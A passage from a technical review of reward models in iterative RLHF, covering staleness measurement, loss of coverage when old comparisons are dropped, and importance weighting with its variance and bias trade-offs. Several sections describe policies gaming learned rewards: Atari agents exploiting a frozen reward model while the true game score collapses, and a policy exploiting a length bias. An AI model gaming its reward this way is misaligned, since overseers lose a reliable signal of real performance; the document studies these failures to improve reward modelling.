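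When the other models' responses made up a quarter of the training pairs, accuracy on the policy's outputs was only 0.4 points lower than with none, and accuracy on UltraFeedback was 10.2 points higher. The total number of pairs was constant, so these responses replaced new ones. A developer who keeps old comparisons in addition to new ones would lose even less accuracy. However, UltraFeedback's responses are not from earlier versions of the same policy, so they may be more or less useful than a project's own old data.

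Training on the current policy's outputs also helps reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained such models to guide reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks. Those trained on the policy's own outputs led to better results than those trained on other outputs, and better than a much larger model that was only given instructions on how to judge.

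Accuracy can hold steady as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter policy through reinforcement learning and checked the reward for all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. The reward, an estimated probability that the answer was correct, differed from the true success rate by about 7 percentage points on average, and this gap stayed flat during training. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Whether an answer is correct does not depend on the policy's style or an annotator's taste, so this kind of reward may hold up better than one learned from preferences.

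Public benchmarks don't compare a reward model's accuracy on earlier and later batches. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses, using 1,865 prompts and a fixed set of responses, most of them from 20 language models. Across 113 reward models, scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the models selected the best of 16 answers from a single policy. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. In experiments with 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they suited the policy they were training.

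Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they did not suit the policy being trained. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different line of language models than the policy, or was trained on different prompts. A fixed benchmark cannot detect this kind of mismatch. It also cannot detect staleness, because a reward model's score on it stays the same however much the policy changes.

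### How to measure staleness

Combining test pairs from every round, as the Llama 2 team did, makes staleness hard to see because the newest batch's share of the test set shrinks with each round. The team held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, so after 14 batches the newest made up a fourteenth of the set. If accuracy on the newest batch fell from 73% to 57% and stayed at 73% on the others, overall accuracy would fall by just 1.1 points.

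The same thing happens in the later Meta results. The November reward model had an accuracy of 0.619 on the December batch but 0.720 on all the static data up to the end of December. On this combined test, the four models scored 0.652, 0.672, 0.720 and 0.746, a steady rise that Nie and colleagues see as evidence that the quality of their preference data accumulated. But each model had trained on more of the test's batches than the one before, so the scores would have risen even if the models had become no better at judging new outputs.

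Holding out a random sample has the same weakness as combining batches. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, compared tests on a random sample with tests on later days. It measured how likely a model was to rank a clicked item above an unclicked one, which is similar to a reward model's accuracy on pairs. For one starting date, all three models scored about 1.4 percentage points higher on the random sample than on later days. For another, the difference was less than 0.1 points in either direction. Results from a single starting date can therefore misrepresent how quickly a model goes stale.

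A better approach is to repeat Meta's matrix with test data clearly separated from training data. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of neural networks under changing data, sets aside 30% of each period for testing. It tests a model on only this portion of the periods that overlap its training data, but on all the data from later periods, because the model has seen none of it. A developer could do the same with rounds of comparisons and also test reward models trained without the older rounds.

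The matrix would still mix response shift with label drift. Three further tests of the same reward model would help to separate them:

1. Old pairs with their original labels.
2. The same old pairs, labelled again by current annotators.
3. New pairs that the current policy writes for the same prompts, labelled by the same annotators.

A fall in accuracy between the first and second tests suggests label drift. A fall between the second and third suggests response shift, but it also includes the effect of any increase in difficulty. To estimate that effect, the developer can train another reward model on separate pairs from the current policy and measure its accuracy on the third test. With 1,000 pairs in each test, a difference of 5 percentage points is a little over twice its standard error, so much smaller tests would detect only the largest changes.

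The quality of the labels matters as much as their number. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in one dataset and trained reward models on different versions of the labels. For reward models that score each response separately, like those in the matrix, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2% when the test used one randomly chosen label per pair. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the model that reached 60.2% improved from 66.8% to 71.0%. A test with single labels could also hide a real decline. However, agreed labels cost more, and a test limited to them leaves out the close calls that become more common as the policy improves.

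For some tasks, developers can avoid human labels. *RLAnything* (2026) tests reward models on a policy's own attempts at computer tasks, with 16 attempts per task. The outcome of the task shows whether an attempt succeeded. To label the steps, a stronger model judges each one eight times, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Avoiding human labels makes frequent testing affordable, but any bias in the stronger model carries over into the step labels.

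A developer needs to know how widely a reward model spreads its scores on current outputs, as well as how accurately it ranks them. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on other models' responses also gave the policy's outputs more similar scores, with a variance of 0.314, compared with 0.630 for the one trained entirely on the policy's outputs. When scores are close together, reinforcement learning proceeds slowly because good and bad responses receive nearly the same reward. When the researchers deliberately compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model, the policy improved more slowly than it did with less accurate ones.

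In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found only a weak correlation, below 0.4, between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward. The correlation usually improved when they ignored mistakes in which the wrongly favoured response still scored below the policy's average, since reinforcement learning rarely makes such responses more common. Many mistakes on pairs of poor early answers may be harmless for the same reason. Giving more weight to test pairs that were more probable under the policy did not consistently improve the correlation, so reweighting an old test set is a doubtful substitute for collecting a new one.

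Between tests, developers can watch for warning signs that need no new labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreements between different checks, and responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support. For example, on prompts from users, the reward model scored responses from the twelfth version of Meta's chat model above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but on internal conversations it did so 43.7% of the time. When the new version was tested on users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning and try to keep such win rates below 65%.

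## What is lost when old comparisons are dropped

A reward model trained only on the latest round of comparisons can be accurate on current outputs but wrong about other responses it will have to score. Coverage is the extent to which the training comparisons represent the responses the reward model will be used on, and dropping old comparisons can only reduce it. The loss matters if the next policy produces responses similar to the old ones, during training or afterwards.

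### New pairs leave part of the reward undetermined

In the length example, the current policy's pairs compare z = 1 with z = 2. For a reward function of the form bz + cz², these pairs determine only that b + 3c = −1. Infinitely many such functions meet that condition, and the table shows four of them.

| b | c | Predicted chance that the longer response wins a current pair | Predicted chance that the longer response wins an old pair | Length with the highest reward |
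|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 73% | 1 |
| 5 | −2 | 27% | 95% | 1.25 |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | 27% | 40% | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% | 0 |

The first row is the true reward. All four rows are exactly right about current pairs, so new comparisons cannot distinguish the true reward from the others, however many the developer collects. The training method therefore determines which row is learned. Gradient descent from b = c = 0 moves c three times as far as b at every step, because the two responses in a current pair differ by 1 in length and by 3 in squared length. It ends at the third row, a reward model that prefers an empty answer to one of the best length.

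The old pairs determine b + c, the gap in reward between z = 0 and z = 1. With 100 old pairs, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23 and the true gap is 1, so the reward model would almost certainly learn that very short answers are worse. In this example, discarding 99% of 10,000 old pairs therefore does little harm, but discarding all of them leaves the reward for short answers to chance.

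Real reward models start from pretrained language models, so they may well give an empty answer a low score even without comparisons that teach them to. Pretraining is less likely to help with preferences specific to a project, such as how much detail its annotators like.

### How much coverage a policy needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define two coverage conditions for comparisons whose responses come from a reference policy, usually the SFT policy. Both limit how much more probable a response can be under a new policy π than under the reference policy:

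π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

Global coverage requires a single constant C such that π(y|x) ≤ C·π_ref(y|x) for every prompt x, response y and policy π, where π_ref is the reference policy. Since π could be a policy that always gives the same response, the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the inequality only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

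For RLHF with a KL penalty, local coverage is enough. Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

C × √(mean squared error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses)

The reward model's errors on responses that are rare in the data barely affect its average error on that data, but they matter more for a policy that produces those responses often. C limits how much this difference in frequency can multiply the average error.

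The bound for DPO has the same form but needs the global constant, and without global coverage DPO has no guarantee. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to fresh samples from the policy, whereas DPO's loss uses only the stored responses, so the policy can shift probability to responses outside the data without penalty. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples to DPO. This raised the win rate of a summarisation model with 2.8 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49 nats. Keeping the policy near the data can therefore partly make up for missing coverage.

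The local condition is weaker than it may seem, because KL divergence is an average, and a small average can still allow a large probability ratio for one response. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, a policy can gain at most 2R by leaving the reference policy, so a penalty of β per nat keeps the divergence below 2R/β. By the paper's calculation, a divergence of 2 nats allows a response with probability 0.1 under the new policy to be up to e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable as under the reference policy.

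The theory assumes one fixed dataset, but the same ratio can be calculated for several rounds. Suppose the SFT policy gives a certain response with probability 1 in 100 and the latest policy gives it with probability 1 in a million. If the reward model trains only on the latest round, the ratio for the SFT policy is 10,000. If it trains on six rounds of equal size, a sixth of the responses come from the SFT policy, so the ratio cannot exceed 6. The same limit applies to every response and to all six policies that supplied data, but the ratio for the latest policy can rise from 1 to 6. Neither choice limits the ratio for a future policy that produces something new.

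### Restarting from the SFT policy

Outputs like those of the early policies can reappear in later rounds. In each round, a developer can continue reinforcement learning from the latest policy or restart from the SFT policy. According to Wolf and colleagues, the early Anthropic project restarted every time. The first outputs in its last round would therefore have resembled those in its first comparisons.

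If the policy restarts, an old comparison's relevance depends on the whole path of training and not only on where training ends. One way to measure this is to replace the current policy in the importance weight with an average over the path:

Path weight = (the pair's probability under the policy, averaged over all training steps) / (the pair's probability under the policy that wrote it)

If the policy stays very close to the SFT policy for the first tenth of training, a round-one comparison has a path weight of about 0.1 or more. Its ordinary importance weight, calculated from the final policy, could be one millionth.

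Reward-model errors on the responses a policy gives early in training can determine what the policy ends up learning. In the length example, a restarted policy begins with responses at z = 0 and z = 1. The reward model in the third row of the table scores z = 0 higher, so training moves the policy towards empty answers from the first step. A policy that continued from the previous round would improve at first, as its answers shortened from z = 2 towards z = 1, before they became too short.

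Restarting was also more reliable when Wolf and colleagues compared starting points over four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy judged by a gold reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this failure to recover to a loss of variety in the outputs after prolonged training. With the same sampling method, policies that restarted improved every round. Policies that started from a point between the previous round's initial and final parameters improved steadily on average, but they did not catch up with the restarted policies, and the worst runs did not recover.

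Restarting throws away earlier optimisation and limits how far the policy can develop. Wolf and colleagues found that keeping all the comparisons worked best among policies that restarted, but they did not test this for policies that continued. The idea that old comparisons matter more after a restart is therefore an inference from the coverage argument.

### Reward models that could not train a fresh agent

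In earlier work, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested a more extreme restart on simulated robots and video games. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, they trained a reward model alongside one agent, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new agent from random parameters. They call it a relearning failure when the new agent does badly by the true reward although the original agent did well.

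Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running fast with little effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, collected in 50 batches and labelled according to the true reward. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and used each one to train five fresh agents.

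Longer training improved the original agents but made the fresh agents perform worse. With 8 million steps, the original agent trained for 160,000 steps between batches and soon became skilled, so most of the comparisons showed good running. With 1 million steps, the comparisons were spread more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the longer run overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. Misspecification is an unlikely explanation because the true reward in HalfCheetah is simple.

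This experiment is the closest of these to dropping early comparisons, because both concentrate the training data on what a skilled policy does. But the researchers changed the mixture by training the agent for longer, not by deleting old pairs from a fixed store, and they did not add poor behaviour back to see whether the fresh agents recovered. The effect is not universal, since longer training did not harm the fresh agents in a small gridworld where an agent had to reach one corner.

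A second gridworld shows more directly how missing coverage causes failure. It has 20 × 20 cells, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer half, and the reward models wrongly gave some of its cells high scores. Some fresh agents trained on a single reward model did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original. The averaged scores had less extreme errors in the outer half, so false high scores were less likely to attract the agent. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so a test on them alone would have missed the problem.

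An older, better-known result comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games with a reward model learned from demonstrations and up to 6,800 labels on pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a graph of one such run, in which the score from the frozen reward model climbs while the game score collapses.

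The frozen reward model failed even though Ibarz and colleagues had trained it on every pair labelled during training. The new agent found loopholes that those pairs did not cover, and nobody labelled them. The researchers saw lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model, because otherwise new labels corrected a loophole soon after the agent began to use it. The Atari result therefore supports collecting new comparisons. It supports keeping old ones only indirectly, by showing that a reward model can be good enough for one agent's path and fail on another's. Leike and colleagues draw the general lesson that a reward model should be accurate even in situations the agent has never visited, so that it encourages the agent to explore good ones and discourages it from exploring bad ones.

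The problem is milder for language models because a new round normally starts from a competent SFT policy rather than from random behaviour, but dropping old comparisons can still reduce coverage. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained only on the policy's own outputs was much less accurate on other models' responses than one that had kept a quarter of those responses in its training data. A reward model trained only on the latest round could similarly lose accuracy on early outputs.

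The reinforcement learning experiments by Malik and colleagues were close to a relearning test because they used finished reward models to train a separate policy. But the worst results came when the reward model and the policy had mismatched base models, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance was due to coverage.

A frozen reward can also stay accurate on the policy's outputs. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen model that scores answers as the reward for reinforcement learning, and the model's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 training steps. Even so, every run that used its continuous score as the reward declined later in training, because the policy exploited a remaining length bias.

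### Faults that can return

Old comparisons also record faults that the policy now rarely shows. Suppose an early policy often invented references, annotators rejected those answers, and the current policy invents them in only 1 response in 100,000. A new round of 10,000 pairs contains 20,000 responses, so the chance that even one of them has an invented reference is about 18%. A reward model trained on that round alone has almost no evidence that invented references are bad. If it scores them highly, reinforcement learning can make them common again.

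Researchers have observed this kind of return in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic images or text, and a discriminator to tell the generator's output from real examples. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, much as a policy learns to raise its reward. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) describes how a discriminator trained only on the newest outputs can lose its ability to recognise old ones. The generator can then go back to producing them, and the cycle can repeat.

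Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, measured how much old outputs can help. They trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real, then used the pictures to train a second network to estimate where a person is looking. Half of the generated images in each of the discriminator's training batches came from the current network and half from a store of earlier outputs. The average error in the estimates was 7.8 degrees with the store and 12.2 degrees without it. Without the store, the pictures also had obvious flaws around the corners of the eyes. The original pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so altering them without using the store made the estimates worse.

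The effect was much smaller for text. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) found that their discriminator gave the generator's current outputs an average 23% chance of being human-written, but gave outputs from one epoch earlier a 31% chance, so it was already slightly worse at recognising older generated text. They then replaced 1% of its training examples with stored outputs. Without these stored outputs, scores on a standard measure of overlap with human-written text fell only from 20.55 to 20.52 for generated questions and from 16.86 to 16.72 for summaries.

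The number of old examples needed may also depend on how many ways a model can go wrong. In *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), a single old example was enough to stabilize a toy GAN with one adjustable parameter. According to the paper, however, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so storing old examples is an inefficient remedy for complex data. The length example, where 100 old pairs were enough, doesn't show how many a language model would need.

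A GAN's generated image is always a fake, so its label stays correct, but a preference label can go out of date. A GAN's discriminator also usually learns from scratch, while a reward model's pretraining may already lead it to favour accurate references over invented ones. The return of old faults is therefore a demonstrated problem in GANs but only a plausible one for reward models trained solely on recent comparisons. A developer can test for it by setting aside old comparisons that record known faults, checking that annotators still agree with the labels, and measuring each new reward model's accuracy on them before using it to train a policy.

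## Importance weighting: the formula and its variance

Importance weighting uses only old comparisons to try to recover the reward model that new comparisons from the current policy would have produced. Equal weights do as well or better when the reward model is correctly specified, so importance weighting is worth considering only when the model is misspecified.

### Deriving the weight

Let π_old be the old policy's probability of writing a response. With the chance of drawing the prompt included, the probability of a comparison is then

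P_old = P(prompt) · π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected) · P(chosen preferred)

and P_now has the same form with π_now in place of π_old. A developer wants the average loss over comparisons distributed as P_now but has only comparisons distributed as P_old. Multiplying each old comparison's loss by P_now / P_old closes the gap, because P_old · (P_now / P_old) = P_now. The weighted average over old comparisons therefore has the right expected value. Ackermann and colleagues write out the ratio for preference data, and most of it cancels:

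w = [ π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected) ] / [ π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected) ]

The prompt's probability cancels if the prompts come from the same source as before. The preference probability cancels if people would judge the pair as they did then. If they wouldn't, a factor of P_now(chosen preferred) / P_old(chosen preferred) remains. Suppose the newspaper editors chose "chairman" over "chair" 80% of the time before the new style guide and 20% of the time after it. An old label favouring "chairman" then needs an extra factor of 1/4, and one favouring "chair" needs a factor of 4. But calculating these factors requires knowing the current preferences, which the reward model is supposed to learn, so in practice the weight doesn't correct for label drift.

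A variant of the length example illustrates the correction. The old policy writes responses of length 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the current policy writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Lengths in the pair | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share of current pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 36% | 1/6 | 6% |
| 0 and 2 | 12% | 1 | 12% |
| 1 and 2 | 6% | 6 | 36% |

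The remaining 46% of pairs have two responses of equal length and don't affect the slope of a linear reward. Without weights, the old pairs give a slope of +0.31, so the reward model favours longer answers. Weighting the same pairs, with the same labels, changes the slope to −0.31, the best linear slope for current outputs.

### Overlap and known probabilities

Importance weighting requires the old policy to have some chance of writing any response that the current policy writes. This fails in the original length example, where the old policy wrote only lengths 0 and 1 and the current policy writes only lengths 1 and 2, so the old policy had no chance of writing a response of length 2. Every old pair also includes a response of length 0, which the current policy never writes, so every weight is zero and no data remain.

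Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models formally meet this condition because the softmax function that produces their token probabilities never returns exactly zero. Sampling settings can break it, though, since many systems sample only from the most probable tokens and the rest can never appear. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a summary of a technical report on a Chinese language model, the model's developers keep the same truncation during training. The weight also depends on temperature, which controls how random sampling is. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their training pairs at a temperature of 1.0 but the policy's responses during reinforcement learning at 0.7, so an exact weight would use probabilities at those two temperatures.

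The denominator also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. Developers can record this when they collect the response. *HarnessX* (2026), a system that trains AI agents on stored attempts from many earlier versions, runs each attempt once through the version that produced it and saves the token probabilities to disk. Even so, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same response (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, *VESPO*, 2026). A consistent discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token would change the weight of a pair with 1,000 tokens in total by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

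Calculating the weights takes relatively little compute. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, Ackermann and colleagues did it in about 10 minutes on eight GPUs, before 42 minutes of reward-model training.

### Comparisons from several rounds

After several rounds, the stored pairs come from several policies. Weighting each pair against the policy that generated it is valid, but the same pair can get very different weights depending on which round produced it. Suppose there are two rounds of equal size and the current policy generated the second. If a pair has a probability of one in a million under the round-one policy and one in a hundred under the round-two policy, its weight is 10,000 if it came from round one and 1 if it came from round two.

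It is better to divide by the average probability under all the policies that supplied data:

w = π_now(a) · π_now(b) / Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · πⱼ(a) · πⱼ(b)

The two responses are a and b, and round j supplied nⱼ of the n comparisons. The products stay inside the sum because the same policy wrote both responses in a pair. The pair in the example now has a weight of about 2, whichever round it came from. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) shows that weights of this kind give unbiased estimates as long as the average of the past policies covers the current policy, even if some of the past policies don't cover it individually.

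If the current policy is one of those in the average, the weights also have an upper limit (*Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling*, 2024). With k equal rounds, the limit is k. This guarantees that the weighted set's effective sample size, defined below, is at least that of the latest round alone. But if the policies have moved far apart, the newest pairs have weights near k and the older ones have weights near zero. Importance weighting then effectively discards the old comparisons and the coverage they provided.

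Averaging requires the probability of every response under every past policy, so it is not enough to have saved each response's probability under the policy that wrote it. With six rounds, the developer has to keep six models and run every response through all of them. The average also doesn't always give the lowest variance. In *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020) note that the best choice of weights differs from case to case, and they derive an estimator with the minimum variance in every case. It needs a good prediction of the outcomes as well as the probabilities. The estimator was designed to estimate a policy's average reward, and nobody seems to have adapted it to reward-model training.

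### When the source model is unknown

Public preference datasets often mix responses from many models, some of them closed, and may include text written by people. The denominator of the importance weight, which is the probability of the responses under the source that produced them, is then unavailable.

Weighted Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, leaves out the source model's probability and uses the current policy's probability alone as the weight. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is a correct importance weight only if the source model was equally likely to write every possible response. Suppose the current policy writes A and B equally often, but the source model wrote A ten times as often as B. B should then get ten times the weight of A to make up for its rarity. The current policy's probability gives them the same weight, so A still has ten times the influence.

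*RL-PLUS* (2025), which trains a policy partly on outside examples, combines the policy's previous version with a uniform distribution to approximate the unknown source of those examples. This keeps the weights within a reasonable range, but they are only as accurate as the approximation.

One can also estimate the ratio directly from a set of old samples and a set of current ones, without knowing either probability. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that these estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart, which is when a correction would matter most.

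### What the error bound guarantees

Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains after weighting. Let θ_w be the parameters fitted to N weighted comparisons and θ_now the best possible parameters for current pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_now(θ_w) − L_now(θ_now) ≤ 4W · R_N + W · C · √( (2/N) · ln(2/δ) )

W is the largest possible weight, and C is the largest possible loss on one comparison. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the reward model could fit random labels on N pairs. The weighted reward model's loss on current pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most the sum of two terms, one for the model's flexibility and one for chance. Both terms shrink towards zero as comparisons accumulate, whereas the unweighted fit has no such guarantee under misspecification.

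W multiplies both terms because one comparison can contribute a loss of W · C instead of C, and its weighted loss can change W times as fast when the reward model changes. Since the terms usually shrink in proportion to 1/√N, a tenfold increase in W requires a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If C is 10, N is 100,000 and δ is 5%, the chance term is 0.086 · W. With W = 10 it is 0.86, which already exceeds the loss of 0.69 from giving every response the same reward, so the guarantee is useless. If both responses in a pair are 1,000 times as probable as they used to be, W is at least a million.

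The bound is pessimistic because it treats every comparison as if it could have the largest weight. *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (2019) gives a finer bound for the simpler task of estimating one fixed policy's average loss. Its term for the largest weight shrinks as 1/n, while the slower 1/√n term depends on the average squared weight. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) also bounds the variance of a weighted average by the average squared weight divided by N. A developer can therefore tolerate large weights if they are rare enough to keep the average squared weight low.

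### How many comparisons are left

The effective sample size expresses the same quantity as a number of comparisons:

ESS = ( Σ wᵢ )² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) approximates it as N divided by the average squared weight when the weights average 1. In the length example with three possible lengths, the average squared weight is 15.3, so 10,000 old comparisons count as about 650.

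For language models, a rough formula follows from assuming that the logarithms of the probability ratios are normally distributed, with the same KL divergence K for each response:

1. For responses from the old policy, let ln(π_now / π_old) have variance v. The ratio must average 1, which fixes the mean of its logarithm at −v/2.
2. For responses from the current policy, the mean of the same logarithm is +v/2. By definition this mean is the KL divergence, so v = 2K.
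3. A comparison's log weight is the sum of two such logarithms, one for each response, so its variance is 4K.
4. When log weights are normal with variance 4K, the average squared weight is exp(4K) times the square of the average weight.

The effective fraction of the comparisons is therefore exp(−4K).

| KL divergence K | Effective fraction | Effective size of 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 13.5% | about 13,500 |
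| 1 nat | 1.8% | about 1,800 |
| 2 nats | 0.034% | about 34 |
| 3 nats | 0.0006% | less than 1 |

These divergences are small by the standards of policy training, where tens of nats are common. The closer of Song and colleagues' two summarisation models ended at 49 nats, which gives an effective fraction of about 10⁻⁸⁵.

Response length accounts for much of this variance. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences at each token compound and the variance grows exponentially with length, as Shen and colleagues explain. If the policies diverge by 0.02 nats per token, K is 1 nat for a 50-token response, 2 nats for 100 tokens and 30 nats for 1,500.

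Assuming that the log ratio is normally distributed is partly justified, because it is a sum over many tokens. But the effective fraction depends on the extreme tail, where the assumption is least reliable. In the length example, K is 0.90 nats and the formula predicts an effective fraction of 2.8%. The true figure is 6.5%, because no weight in that example can exceed 36.

Variance may also be too strict a test. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, and that a test based on variance often gives a much larger number. At K = 2, a typical pair from the current policy has a log weight of about +4. About 230 of 100,000 old pairs have a log weight at least that high, so the sample contains relevant pairs even though the effective sample size is only 34. A pair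 of responses has a divergence of 2K, so about exp(2K) comparisons are needed. 100,000 comparisons are therefore enough up to about K = 5.8 nats, although the effective sample size already falls to 1 at 2.9 nats. At 30 nats, about 10²⁶ comparisons are needed.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging reliability by the variance observed in the sample. At K = 2, the average squared weight comes mostly from pairs with log weights around 12, and only about one old pair in 130 million has a weight that large. A sample of 100,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the effective sample size calculated from it will be too high.

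### Reducing the variance at the price of bias

The usual remedies make the weights more equal. The reward model then fits something between the old distribution of pairs and the current one. In the length example, the trade-off looks like this:

| Weights | Fitted slope (best for current pairs: −0.31) | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | +0.31 | 100% |
| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 0 | 39% |
| Clipped at 2 | −0.08 | 35% |
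| Relative, with a 10% share for the current policy | −0.21 | 20% |
| Full | −0.31 | 6.5% |

Clipping replaces w with min(w, c), where c is the largest weight allowed. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) presents it as a way to limit the long right tail of the weights. Clipping leaves weights below c unchanged but under-represents the pairs that have become much more common, which are the ones most characteristic of the current policy.

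Self-normalising divides every weight by the average weight. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives the formula for cases where one of the probabilities is known only up to a constant. Self-normalising helps when estimating an average but does little when training a reward model, where only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Normalising within each small training batch does affect the model, but it introduces bias by inflating the weights in batches that contain nothing relevant. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that self-normalised estimates need essentially as many samples as ordinary ones.

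Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. This multiplies the log weight by η and its variance by η², so the variance falls from 4K to 4η²K and the effective fraction becomes

exp( −4 · η² · K )

With K = 2 and η = 0.5, 100,000 comparisons count as about 13,500 instead of 34. The bias arises because, as the analysis by Shen and colleagues shows, any transformed weight is an exact importance weight for some other distribution. For flattening, that distribution is proportional to π_old^(1−η) · π_now^η, a blend of the two policies. Under the normal assumption, the blend lies η²K nats from the old policy. To keep a tenth of the comparisons effective, a developer can therefore correct for a shift of at most ln(10)/4 = 0.58 nats, however far the policy has moved. If it has moved 30 nats, η has to be about 0.14.

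Relative weights divide by a mixture of the two policies instead of the old policy alone:

w_rel = P_now / ( α · P_old + (1 − α) · P_now )

These weights can never exceed 1/(1 − α) in the notation of Ackermann and colleagues, where α is the old policy's share, so with α = 0.9 the limit is 10. In the original proposal, *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011), and in later work such as *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021), α is the current distribution's share and the limit is 1/α. Using Ackermann and colleagues' value of 0.9 in that notation would give a limit of 1.11 and almost no correction. The formula resembles the one for several rounds, where the weights are unbiased because the comparisons come from the mixture in the denominator. Here all the comparisons come from the old policy, so including the current policy in the denominator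 introduces bias.

Per-token averaging takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is the same as flattening a response's ratio with η = 1/T, where T is its length in tokens. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses it in reinforcement learning because changes in a few tokens could otherwise make a response's ratio fluctuate wildly. However, the correction weakens as responses get longer, a problem that *ReSPO* (2026) and Shen and colleagues both analyse. Suppose two responses, one of 20 tokens and one of 400, have each become less probable by 0.05 nats per token. Their true ratios are 0.37 and two billionths, but per-token averaging assigns 0.95 to both.

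Other remedies from policy training do not transfer easily. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that point, which is unbiased and has lower variance than the full product. A reward model cannot use this because its loss depends on two complete responses and has no separate term for each token. Shen and colleagues replace the weight of a better-than-average response with w² · exp(3(1 − w)), which equals 1 at w = 1 but only 0.00015 at w = 5. This prevents one stale response from dominating a policy update, but in a reward-model loss it would give almost no weight to the old pairs that have become most typical of current outputs.

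In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues combined relative weights at α = 0.9 with flattening at η = 0.001. They describe the flattening as roughly a per-token average for responses of 106 tokens, but a per-token average would require η = 1/106, or about 0.009. With η = 0.001, the largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.0023. If the policy has moved 30 nats and the log ratios are normal, the weights of old comparisons typically differ by about 1%.

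## Importance weighting in experiments

Ackermann and colleagues ran the fullest test of importance weighting on reward models, calling their method off-policy corrected reward modelling. They collected comparisons once, from the SFT policy, and reused them at every later stage of training. The method produced clearly better policies than standard training, but the weights probably contributed very little to the improvement on language tasks.

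### The algorithm

The method builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. PPO also trains a value network, which predicts how much reward a response will earn, and it raises the probability of responses that beat the prediction. The method runs as follows:

1. The SFT policy writes pairs of responses, and a judge labels them.
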